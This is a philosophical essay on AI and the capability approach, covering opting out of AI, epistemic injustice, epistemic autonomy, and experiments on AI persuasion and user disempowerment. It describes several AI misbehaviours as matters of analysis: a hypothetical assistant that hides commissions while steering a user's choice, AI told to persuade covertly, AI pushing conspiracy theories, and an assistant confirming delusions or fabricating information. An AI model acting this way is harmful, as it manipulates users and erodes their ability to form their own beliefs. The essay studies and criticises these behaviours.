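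Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that a person has a human right to a technology most clearly when nothing else will secure some basic right, as when a drug is the only way to prevent mass deaths in an epidemic. They think many ordinary uses of AI do not yet meet this condition. They would also accept a looser condition, under which the technology need only be the best feasible means of securing the right. Their example is telephones in low-income countries, which have helped people earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies, often with fewer obstacles than other kinds of aid. Two billion people still have no internet access, so they are far from having even the minimum that Buccella describes. In many places, people may need a clinic or a school more urgently.

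Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also note that human rights entitle people to the technology only until their basic needs are met. They use other arguments for the stronger conclusion that everyone, however well off, should benefit materially from advanced technology. One is that sharing an enormous benefit may require relatively little sacrifice from its owners. Another is that people's chances in life depend largely on where they are born, through no merit or fault of their own. These are reasons to distribute the gains from AI widely, but they do not show that anyone without AI is below a threshold. A theory of minimum levels such as Nussbaum's needs only the claim that is limited to basic needs.

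### When people can refuse

Buccella's argument requires a society to let people opt out of using AI, but she thinks they may need AI to do so. For example, they may need AI-powered security software to protect their privacy from other AI systems. Similarly, a doctor may recommend a treatment to a patient from an ethnic minority based on an AI system's statistics. The patient can make an informed refusal only if they can find out which people the data describe and how such systems can be biased. Buccella adds that if patients don't have to do this research themselves, a public authority must do it for them, and that the authority would have to use AI.

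This looks circular, because people who can refuse AI only by using AI cannot really refuse it. I think the difficulty arises because Buccella conflates several things a person might want. The patient wants to know about AI, which does not require using it, just as people can learn about a drug's side effects without taking it. The person with the security software wants protection from other people's AI and may well need AI for that, but this is self-defence, not opting out. It is also unclear why the public authority would have to use AI. For example, it could let every patient ask for a second opinion from a doctor who has not seen the program's recommendation, and it would not need AI to enforce that rule.

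Buccella softens the claim in her 2023 post. She says that preserving the freedom to opt out sometimes requires resisting AI altogether, and that groups who suffer from biased systems should be able to appeal decisions made with AI or veto its use. This removes the circularity where a veto is possible, but it raises the question of what people get instead.

Declining a functioning also differs from declining a technology. When Gandhi fasted, he declined the functioning itself. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis still wants to be healthy and wants a doctor to diagnose her another way, so she has a real option to refuse only if another way exists and is good enough to keep her above the threshold. In Buccella's bicycle city, an alien who won't ride has no such option. Nobody punishes or discriminates against the alien, but bicycles are the only transport, so the alien cannot go anywhere.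 To make refusal a real option, the city would have to provide other transport, such as a bus.

Alternatives also tend to disappear as other people adopt a technology, even if nobody intends it. In Sen's example, each family that buys a car has a good reason to, but the bus service gets worse as it loses passengers, and no family can keep it running alone. Similarly, a patient can insist on a human diagnosis while most doctors still diagnose without AI, but that right may be worth little if doctors stop practising the skill. Maintaining an alternative costs money, and the cost per user rises as the number of users falls. So individual freedom of choice, which is enough for most consumer goods, is not enough to keep these alternatives available.

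In some cases, people cannot meaningfully refuse AI as individuals. If a hospital uses a program to rank patients for transplants, a patient cannot leave the ranking and keep a place in the queue. *The urban right to AI* observes that residents cannot easily opt out of public infrastructure. When a system makes one decision for many people at once, they can only control it collectively or appeal against its effects on them.

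Not every refusal deserves protection. Buccella distinguishes in a note between declining to ride a bicycle and declining to wear a mask in a pandemic, because the reasons for a rule matter. A surgeon who refused to use an AI system that clearly saved lives could not defend the refusal as a private choice, since it would harm patients.

### Human review and offline access in law

European law already gives people some power to veto or appeal automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person still has a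 form of appeal, because the organisation must at least let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can count as a decision by a machine alone if a lender draws strongly on the score. The bookkeeper, whose application no recruiter saw, might be able to make a similar argument. Reform is moving toward letting people appeal automated decisions. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the EU's exception for contracts easier to use.

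An appeal helps less than it seems to if the human reviewer sees only the program's score, or has time only to confirm it. The appeal also comes after the decision, when the firm may already have filled the job. For the bookkeeper, a real alternative to the program would be a reviewer who reads her application from the beginning, before the firm makes an offer.

Guaranteed offline access protects people who cannot or do not want to use a digital service. In 2023 voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life, to the cantonal constitution. The Brussels region adopted a more concrete rule in 2024, requiring public offices that offer services online to keep other channels open, such as a counter and a telephone line. This would satisfy the patient in the earlier example who needs to book an appointment without the internet,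 but not someone who objects to AI, because a clerk can type a paper form into a computer and let a program decide.

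## Being heard: the capability to contribute knowledge

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone the reviewer does not believe. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that being able to give knowledge to others, and to get a fair hearing for it, is important enough to be a central capability. Her argument does not depend on AI, but understanding what a fair hearing involves is more urgent now that chatbots can question people at length about their lives without anyone acting on the answers.

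### Fricker's proposal

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker described two ways of wronging people as knowers. *Testimonial injustice* happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Hermeneutical injustice* happens when people cannot make sense of an experience, or get others to understand it, because their group has had too little part in shaping their society's shared concepts.

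*Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) illustrates testimonial injustice with the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of killing Dickie Greenleaf, but Dickie's father dismisses her as hysterical and lovelorn, a prejudice Ripley has encouraged. Fricker does not count Ripley's own conduct as testimonial injustice, because he knows that Marge has good reasons. She reserves the terms "testimonial injustice" and "hermeneutical injustice" for wrongs that nobody commits on purpose. Good intentions don't always prevent these wrongs, because a sincere listener may still lack the concepts to understand what somebody is saying.

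Fricker (2015), in *Epistemic Contribution as a Central Human Capability*, treats both wrongs as ways of frustrating a single capability, which she calls epistemic contribution. It covers giving information, as when a tenant reports that her walls are damp, and giving interpretations, as when she argues that what her landlord calls condensation is really neglect. Fricker claims only that if there is a universal list of capabilities, epistemic contribution belongs on it.

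The capability to contribute knowledge is what Nussbaum calls a combined capability, since it depends on how other people respond as well as on what the speaker can do. The education researchers Walker and Boni quote Fricker's remark that, for people who are not heard, the capability "thins or vanishes altogether in some contexts". For example, the police may not listen to a woman whose colleagues treat her as an authority.

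Fricker's first argument is about well-being. According to Beck's review of *The Equal Society*, which includes Fricker's chapter, Fricker thinks Nussbaum's list favours practical over theoretical reason. She also applies to knowledge Wolff and de-Shalit's idea that people need to give as well as receive. Her criticism of Nussbaum is only partly fair, because the item "senses, imagination and thought" on Nussbaum's list covers reasoning about matters of fact. But that item mostly concerns what people can do with their own minds, and barely covers whether anybody listens. People do need to give, but it is less clear that someone who often gives care or money and rarely gives knowledge lives below a minimum of dignity.

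Her second argument, about equal standing among citizens, gives a better reason to treat epistemic contribution as an entitlement. Fricker draws on Elizabeth Anderson's standard of equal citizenship and on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are free only if others cannot interfere with them arbitrarily. Public institutions must therefore let people contest such interference. Fricker (2013) points out that Pettit's conditions for a proper hearing do not cover the danger that people may lose their case because of an unjust deficit in how credible or intelligible others find them. Such people can use every formal channel of complaint and still be subject to arbitrary interference.

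This argument also sets the threshold, which is the basic level of the capability that each person needs for equal standing as a citizen. Citizens must be able to contribute, but they do not have to contribute equally, or at all.

In a review of *The Equal Society*, Schipper (2017) uses the example of rape to show what Fricker's standard requires. Victims must be able to learn the concept and apply it to what happened to them, and the police and courts must then take their testimony seriously. But he objects to making such capabilities a necessary condition of equality, because some people are physically or psychologically unable to contribute. He thinks it is more egalitarian to respect people equally whether or not they can make themselves understood.

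Schipper is right that equal respect cannot depend on having something to tell, but Fricker can accept this if she holds that people are owed a hearing *because* they are equals, not that being heard makes them equal. On this reading, a society that ignores what some citizens know fails to treat them as equals. A person who cannot contribute is still an equal, and those around her should still try to find out what she wants.

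### People left in ignorance or error

Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, accept most of this but think Fricker has identified only one of several capabilities. Suppose a company runs a campaign to persuade the families near its factory that the fumes are harmless. The company commits a wrong that concerns knowledge, because it deliberately misleads the families about something that matters to them, even though nobody has refused to listen to them and there may be no prejudice against them.

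Mudd and Bobadilla call the capability these families lack *epistemic retrieval*. It includes seeking and interpreting information, weighing evidence, asking for advice and judging which sources to trust. They stress that access to information, like access to any other resource, is not enough by itself.

Fricker has already conceded much of this point. In her 2017 chapter she accepts a distributive kind of epistemic injustice, in which people receive less than their fair share of education, expert advice or information. Mudd and Bobadilla reply that her account of capabilities still leaves this injustice out. They suspect that she emphasises contribution to avoid portraying powerless people as passive recipients of other people's wisdom. They answer that retrieving knowledge is active too, since people have to decide what they need to know and how to find it.

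Mudd and Bobadilla's second objection is that poverty and illiteracy can prevent people from ever learning to question an authority or to describe unjust treatment. Fricker thinks that almost everyone develops the necessary internal capability in childhood, simply by growing up among people who share information and try to understand one another, and that the trouble usually starts later, when others refuse to listen. Against her, they cite the United Nations' Human Development Report for 2019, which describes inequalities that begin at birth and accumulate, and large differences between countries in the quality of education.

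The two sides seem to have different abilities in mind. Almost every child learns to tell people what she has seen, but a villager who wants to dispute an engineer's report on a dam must be able to read it. Equal standing often requires the second ability, so Mudd and Bobadilla are right to count schooling as part of securing epistemic contribution.

In their own account, epistemic justice requires securing opportunities for everyone to have "minimal epistemic agency", meaning a minimum of activity in pursuit of things such as knowledge, credibility and understanding. Society must give people opportunities to develop the relevant abilities and to use them. They exclude health and food, which people need for every kind of action. They leave inequalities above the minimum alone unless these devalue what people at the minimum have, in which case they expect the public to raise the minimum.

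Mudd and Bobadilla leave the public to decide what the minimum is. One objection is that people nobody listens to will have little influence on how much of a hearing they are owed. Mudd and Bobadilla reply that even unequal societies have some means of widening public discussion, and that a standard of justice needs the broad support such discussion can give it. They do not claim that the result will always be just. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but a critic of its results still needs a standard to judge them by. Fricker's threshold is one such standard, because anyone can ask whether the agreed minimum lets people stand as equals. Her threshold could be combined with Mudd and Bobadilla's wider range of capabilities.

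The case for giving retrieval a separate entry on Nussbaum's list is weaker than the case for contribution. Her entry on senses, imagination and thought already includes reasoning informed by an adequate education, and most of retrieval describes that in more detail. The part about knowing whom to trust is harder to secure through schooling alone, and it affects whether people can form their own beliefs.

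### A chatbot for Syrian refugees

People can have an AI to talk to and still not be heard. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2025) discusses Karim, a chatbot that the Silicon Valley company X2AI launched in March 2016 to support Syrian refugees in Lebanon. Karim conversed in Arabic by text message or Facebook Messenger. X2AI had adapted it from Tess, a chatbot for people in the United States with anxiety or mild depression. Tess supplemented human therapy, whereas refugees used Karim without supervision by trained professionals. The pilot had 60 participants, mostly men and boys, in a country with over a million Syrian refugees.

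Pozzi and De Proost think that programs like this risk *participatory injustice*, a term they take from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. His example is a teacher who willingly answers a student's requests for information but ignores a question that the student meant as a contribution to the inquiry. The teacher fails to treat the student as someone who could help work something out, even though he does not doubt the student's word. The student may lose confidence and stop asking.

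Therapy depends on this kind of participation. Besides reporting symptoms, patients form hypotheses about why they feel as they do, question their beliefs and sometimes replace them. Pozzi and De Proost argue that Karim's design left refugees little room for this, and imposed American ideas of therapy on people with different experiences and needs. They add that the company treated refugees as test subjects instead of involving them in the program's development, possibly because of a stereotype about what refugees could offer.

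The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. Pozzi and De Proost describe their analysis as conceptual, and they have no data on what Karim's users thought of it. They suggest only that prejudice may have played a part. The developers did draw on some Syrians' knowledge. They had trouble with the variety of spoken Arabic, so they hired Syrians to put the program's messages into the Damascus dialect. Karim is also an old system, and current language models can follow a patient's own line of thought much more flexibly.

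A better program would solve only part of the problem, though. Suppose a refugee tells a modern chatbot that her insomnia began when officials moved her family to another camp, and that several neighbours have had the same trouble. The chatbot may reply with sympathy and help her think it through. But if what she said never reaches a clinician or camp official who could act on it, she has contributed nothing to what anyone knows about the camp.

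Pozzi and De Proost also claim that relieving a shortage of therapists does not justify causing epistemic injustice. This seems too strong where people would otherwise have no one to talk to. They cite estimates of about four psychiatrists for every 100,000 people worldwide, and about one in most low- and middle-income countries. If a refugee has no therapist, a chatbot does not deprive her of a hearing she would otherwise have had. It might even help her put her experience into words, especially if she fears that a human listener would judge her. The objection is much stronger when an aid agency has a choice and uses the chatbot in place of staff who would have listened, or treats its existence as proof that refugees' needs have been met.

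To address participatory injustice, Pozzi and De Proost propose treating *epistemic participation* as a capability that designers should protect. They present it as broader than Fricker's capability, which they think concerns only the exchange of information. But Fricker's account also includes interpretations, and she has written that epistemic injustice blocks the flow of doubts and critical ideas. Their proposal does add people's inquiry into themselves, which need not contribute to any shared stock of knowledge. In a note, they place epistemic participation under senses, imagination and thought, one of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list, rather than proposing an eleventh.

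### Whose knowledge language models leave out

When Karim's developers found that the program handled dialects badly, they could hire Syrians. Large language models learn mainly from written text, so people who pass on their knowledge by word of mouth, or whose language has few books and websites, have little influence on the answers. This gap is harder to notice than Karim's problem with dialects, and users may miss it because the models still answer fluently.

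A case Fricker discusses helps explain why this could be an injustice even though nobody intends it. Elizabeth Anderson imagines a court whose list of expert witnesses has not been updated for years, so lawyers keep calling the same white men. No one disbelieves the other experts, because no one asks them. Fricker calls this pre-emptive testimonial injustice. A model trained on published text may similarly repeat earlier publishers' and universities' choices about whom to include. Walker and Boni describe a network of community researchers in Medellín, Colombia, who studied how people in neighbourhoods like their own understand security. The researchers could not join an official research project because they lacked the necessary academic qualifications. If developers select training text by the standing of its source, they may leave out research like this again.

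The court can fix its problem by adding names to the list, but adding more text to a model is not enough, because a community's writings can improve the model's answers without anyone crediting the community or letting it correct a misreading. Some communities may also prefer to keep certain knowledge to themselves, and an approach concerned with capabilities should let them. To have the capability to contribute, people need a way to deal with the model's developers, including a way to refuse to share what they know.

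Language models can also make it easier for some people to retrieve knowledge while giving others fewer chances to contribute it. A young farmer who asks a chatbot about a crop disease may get a good answer faster than by asking her older neighbours. This improves her ability to retrieve knowledge, provided she can tell when the answer is wrong. But if everybody asks a chatbot instead, the neighbours lose an audience for what they know. They may feel this loss keenly, but it does not put them below Fricker's threshold, since equal citizenship does not entitle anyone to be asked about crops. It would be different if the agriculture ministry stopped consulting farmers because it could consult a model.

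### Whether the list already covers it

Contributing knowledge is something people do, so it does not face the objection that it is only a resource or a feature of the surroundings. It is less clear that Nussbaum's list omits it. In a hypothetical clinic, a chatbot takes every patient's history. One patient explains that her pain began when she changed her medication, but the chatbot records only moderate pain lasting six weeks, and the doctor reads only that. A blood test happens to reveal the cause, so her health does not suffer. She is educated, votes, speaks freely and has good friends. The clinic treats all patients the same way, so it has not discriminated against her.

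The clinic still treated her wrongly, because it used her as a source of data and ignored her as a person who could help explain her illness. Affiliation already gives her grounds for this complaint, since it includes being treated as a dignified being. Fricker herself describes, in *Epistemic Injustice and Recognition Theory* (2018), how people whose word is repeatedly downgraded come to sense that others give them a lower status as knowers. Nussbaum's example of a health service that gives good care but neglects affiliation also supports this view.

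A single visit to a clinic does not put a patient below a threshold. But if the police, the benefits office and her employer all treated her the same way, she could no longer take part effectively in decisions about her life, and nobody could plausibly say that she was being treated as an equal. It is therefore hard to describe someone who lacks epistemic contribution in general but is above all ten existing thresholds. This suggests that epistemic contribution is a specification of existing capabilities, with being heard falling under affiliation and having something to say falling under senses, imagination and thought.

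The capability to contribute knowledge may still deserve its own heading, for the reason Wolff and de-Shalit gave when they separated doing good to others from affiliation. Its loss is easy to overlook, because people whom officials don't believe are unlikely to be believed when they complain about it, and people who have no words for an experience may not complain at all. Contributing knowledge also looks like what Wolff and de-Shalit call a fertile functioning. Governments often learn that people lack health care or physical safety because those people tell them, so failing to listen can hide shortfalls in other capabilities.

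As a threshold, Fricker's standard is easier to apply to institutions than to private life. A court could decide whether the police investigated a complaint, or whether a benefits office considered a claimant's evidence before refusing her, but not how much credibility a person is owed at a dinner party. In the clinic, the minimum might be that patients can correct the chatbot's summary and the doctor must read the correction before deciding on treatment.

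## Being able to form one's own beliefs

Being able to judge what one believes is different from being listened to. A patient may get a full hearing from her doctor but only repeat what a chatbot told her the night before, with no way of judging it. This ability has become a more pressing concern because AI systems answer people's questions, choose which facts to mention and argue for conclusions, sometimes more persuasively than human experts.

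*Epistemic autonomy* is being able to form, check and revise one's beliefs by one's own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust. In Nussbaum's terms it is a combined capability, made up of internal abilities and external conditions. The abilities include weighing evidence and noticing when a source has something to gain. The conditions include more than one source to compare, time to think, and a way to find out who is behind a piece of advice.

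### Autonomy, self-reliance and true belief

Epistemic autonomy differs from epistemic agency, which Mudd and Bobadilla understand as the active pursuit of things such as knowledge. A man who spends every evening researching a conspiracy theory has plenty of agency, but he has little autonomy if everything he reads comes from a feed that its owner has filled with support for the theory. He will find only one side however hard he searches.

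Autonomous people can still rely on what others tell them. Someone who believed only what she had verified herself would not know her own date of birth. Autonomy also differs from having true beliefs. A careful juror may convict an innocent person because the evidence is misleading, and a student who copies the right answers cannot tell that they are right.

To see why the definition mentions checking, imagine a village that consults a machine that is always right but that nobody can check. The machine must answer questions whose answers the villagers cannot observe, such as whether a man hanged long ago was guilty. If it forecast the weather instead, they could check it by waiting a day, and after some years of correct forecasts they would have good reason to trust it.

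Reliabilists, who hold that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, may conclude that the villagers know these things. But the villagers would believe the machine just as firmly if it were wrong half the time, so they lack epistemic autonomy even though all their beliefs are true. It is harder to say how bad this is. Checking is valuable mostly because it catches errors, and here there are none. The remaining objection is Nussbaum's complaint about treating people like infants, which only some readers will find convincing. The question matters little in practice, because no real adviser is always right, and people couldn't know that an adviser was always right if they couldn't check it.

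A patient may believe that she needs a blood pressure drug because her doctor says so. She cannot follow the pharmacology, but she knows that the doctor is licensed and earns nothing from the prescription, and that a second doctor agrees. If she learned that the manufacturer was paying both doctors, she would reconsider. Her belief about the drug is second-hand, but her trust in the doctors responds to evidence about them, and that is enough for autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, similarly holds that deferring to somebody is not disempowering in itself.

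A patient who asks her doctor to make every decision without explanation is choosing not to use the capability to form her own beliefs, but she keeps it as long as she could start asking questions again. It would be unreasonable to demand much more than this responsiveness to evidence, since everyone's judgement comes partly from parents and schools they did not choose.

### The argument for protecting it

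The case for protecting epistemic autonomy starts from what people need in order to run their own lives:

1. To plan her life, a person has to assess the reasons for and against her options.
2. A system that selects these reasons, words them and fits them to her personally can lead her to a belief in a way that bypasses her assessment.
3. So her ability to assess reasons needs protection of its own.

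Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether her father should move into a care home. The assistant describes three homes, all of which pay its provider a commission, and doesn't mention that he could stay in his own house with paid help. It emphasizes the danger of falls because she has mentioned that he fell last winter. Everything it tells her is true. She thinks about it carefully and picks one of the three.

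The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, and Nussbaum's item on practical reason already says something close to it. The second step needs more care, because the woman did assess the reasons she had. The assistant bypassed her judgement about which options to consider, a judgement she didn't know she had to make. Yet friends and teachers also select and phrase reasons, and a good doctor describes the risks that matter most to her patient. Such selection helps people think when they could find out how the reasons were chosen and would still accept the selection if they did. The woman could not find out about the commission, and she would probably have looked further if she had known.

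Selecting information for people has some influence on what they think, even when it is done openly. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment with 2,004 American adults on four disputed health topics, including raw milk and water fluoridation. For each topic the researchers wrote twelve mock search results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. A summary does part of a reader's work of choosing which results deserve attention. That can help a busy reader, so an influence on attitudes does not by itself show that the summary bypassed anyone's judgement.

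The third step goes too far as it stands. If the first two are right, people's ability to assess reasons needs protection, but perhaps not separate protection, since a government that took practical reason seriously might already have a duty to deal with hidden commissions.

### The objection that all knowledge rests on testimony

We learn almost everything we know from other people. Few of us, for example, have been to Antarctica or measured the distance to the moon. An AI system may therefore be just another source of information, and relying on it may be no more worrying than relying on an encyclopaedia.

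One reply is that people may come to rely on so few sources that millions of them share the same errors. Suppose a woman asks three neighbours a question, and each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority will be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). If all three got their answer from the same assistant, which is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong just as often as the assistant. The neighbours will also always agree, which she may mistake for confirmation. Asking around is one of the few checks available to people without expertise, and it works only if the sources are at least partly independent. Consulting a second assistant may not help much if its developers trained it on the same text.

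People have depended on a single source before. A state broadcaster could mislead a whole country, and many villagers once had only a priest to ask. A country with one broadcaster is a poor example of epistemic autonomy, so these precedents don't make its loss harmless.

Another reply is that AI systems are unusually persuasive and may have aims their users don't know about. Salespeople have long been persuasive and secretive too, so this reply depends on how good the systems are and whether people can protect themselves. Researchers have run experiments on both questions.

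### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

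The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes, compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
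| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It did not significantly improve their results. (The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the others come from a pooled analysis.)

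The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of *accurate* claims.

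These results show that AI changed people's beliefs, but that doesn't necessarily mean it reduced their autonomy. Someone who changes her mind after hearing 37 relevant facts may be responding reasonably. Whether she used her judgement depends on whether the quality of what she heard affected her belief. The experiments give more cause for concern on this point. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. People seem to have responded to the amount of evidence without being able to judge its quality.

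Humans who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, so this weakness is not specific to AI. It may be smaller when people can take their time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. AI's effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders, although one might have expected them to if this were true. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered a new bonus after about four and a half months.

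People whose views mostly return to where they were have not permanently lost control of their beliefs, but a temporary shift two weeks before an election may be enough to change their vote. The experiments do not show what happens to people who talk to the same assistant every day. The participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do better against AI than a debater did.

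### When the persuader's aims are hidden

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a study in which AI systems were instructed to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that they were trying to persuade them. This is closer to the care-home case, because the participants lacked a fact that a sensible person would want when deciding how far to trust an adviser.

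*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests what happens when people have more of this information. Some participants saw a general warning before a conversation with an AI that tried to change their views, and others did not. In one of the studies, a third group also learned the AI's specific motives. The main finding, as stated in the title, is that this light intervention offers some protection.

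If warning people about an AI's aim changes how far their opinions move, they can still adjust their trust when they have a reason to, and concealing the aim takes that reason away. However, a smaller shift is not always a sign of better judgement, because a warning could make people resist true claims along with false ones. A better test would be whether people who know the AI's motives become more selective about which claims they accept. Telling people only that a machine is writing may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

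The objection from testimony can be answered, but only in some cases. None of the differences between AI and human informants is absolute. But trusting other people is reasonable largely because we can compare what they tell us, learn about their interests and take time to think, as the patient did with her two doctors. Comparing AI systems helps less when they share errors, their interests are harder to learn when their aims are hidden, and we have less time to think about each claim when they make very many. When all three problems occur together, the usual justification for relying on testimony fails. Otherwise AI is just another informant, as when somebody asks a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia and could look it up in an atlas.

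### Trials in which AI made beliefs more accurate

AI can also leave people better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants' belief in true statements rose and their belief in false ones fell, to almost the same extent with both tools. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

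Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result from two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

Conspiracy theories are a harder case, because believers have often already heard and rejected the official account. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained what had convinced them. An AI system restated each theory as a single claim, which participants rated from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI. According to the paper's subtitle, these dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. The accuracy of the resulting beliefs therefore depends heavily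 on what the system's deployers want it to do.

People can gain more accurate beliefs without gaining autonomy, as the village with the infallible machine shows. The trials by Luettgau and colleagues are encouraging for both accuracy and autonomy. Participants used a chatbot to do their own research on a topic, so they had some control over what to ask and when to stop, and they did no worse than with a search engine. People can therefore use either tool for this kind of research, and having alternatives helps make checking possible.

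### Handing over one's judgement

The experiments mostly concern AI that sets out to change people's minds. Sharma and colleagues instead studied ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. In their paper, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

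A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion or fabricates information has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Another AI model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard for such a short scale.

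According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant.

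Most of these users were not victims of a hidden persuader. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement. One might conclude that they were only opting out, like the patient who leaves everything to her doctor. That is plausible for someone who asks for help with one difficult letter. It is less plausible for users who told Claude that they could not think for themselves, because opting out requires being able to opt back in. (Whether heavy use also weakens the underlying skill is a separate question.)

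User satisfaction cannot settle the matter either. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Capability theorists distrust contentment as evidence because a person whose view of reality has become distorted is badly placed to notice it.

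The study has an important limit as evidence about epistemic autonomy, though, because its definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes rather than capacities, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who reasons well from misleading evidence is partly disempowered on this definition but may be fully autonomous. Someone in the village with the infallible machine is not autonomous on factual or historical questions, yet her beliefs would pass the test. The study also considers each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a user checked Claude's answer with a friend the next day. It identifies situations where people may be losing autonomy, but finding out whether they are would require following them over time.

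### Risse's epistemic rights

The philosopher Mathias Risse wants to use human rights to protect people's position as knowers. In *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights*, Risse (2021) argues that the Universal Declaration of 1948 responded to the dangers of an industrial, pre-digital world and now needs additions. He starts from *epistemic actorhood*, a person's place in a system that exchanges information. He means "actor" in the theatrical sense, because people mostly follow scripts about knowledge written by others. Each person plays four roles, and Risse attaches rights to each.

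| Role | What the person does | Main rights Risse proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knower | Seeks information and learns | Better education, including digital literacy; protection from the systematic spread of falsehoods |
| Member of a community of knowers | Helps maintain shared standards of inquiry | A part in designing how society produces and uses knowledge |
| Individual whom others know about | Reveals information, knowingly or not | Protection of personal data and reputation, including against deepfakes |
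| Member of a group that others know about | Contributes to patterns in collected data | Broadly shared control over those data |

Risse considers the last of these rights the most important real addition to the existing ones, but it mainly concerns data about people rather than the formation of their beliefs. The rights of the individual knower matter most for epistemic autonomy, though one of them can also weaken it. Risse wants governments and companies to stop the systematic spread of falsehoods that undermine independent decisions. But whoever removes falsehoods also selects the reasons that people encounter. If citizens cannot find out what the moderators removed and why, or appeal against it, the removals also partly undermine their ability to decide independently.

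Risse also thinks that if machines far more intelligent than humans take part in society, people might need a further right to exercise genuinely human intelligence. They would hold this right against the machines as well as against one another. He hopes to persuade the machines to respect it with arguments from philosophers who explain why human life has meaning without God. Bertrand Russell, for example, admired the human mind's freedom to examine and criticise a universe indifferent to it, and Ronald Dworkin thought the complexity of human life and the effort invested in it gave it a kind of sacredness. Risse adds that these machines would owe their existence to human intelligence.

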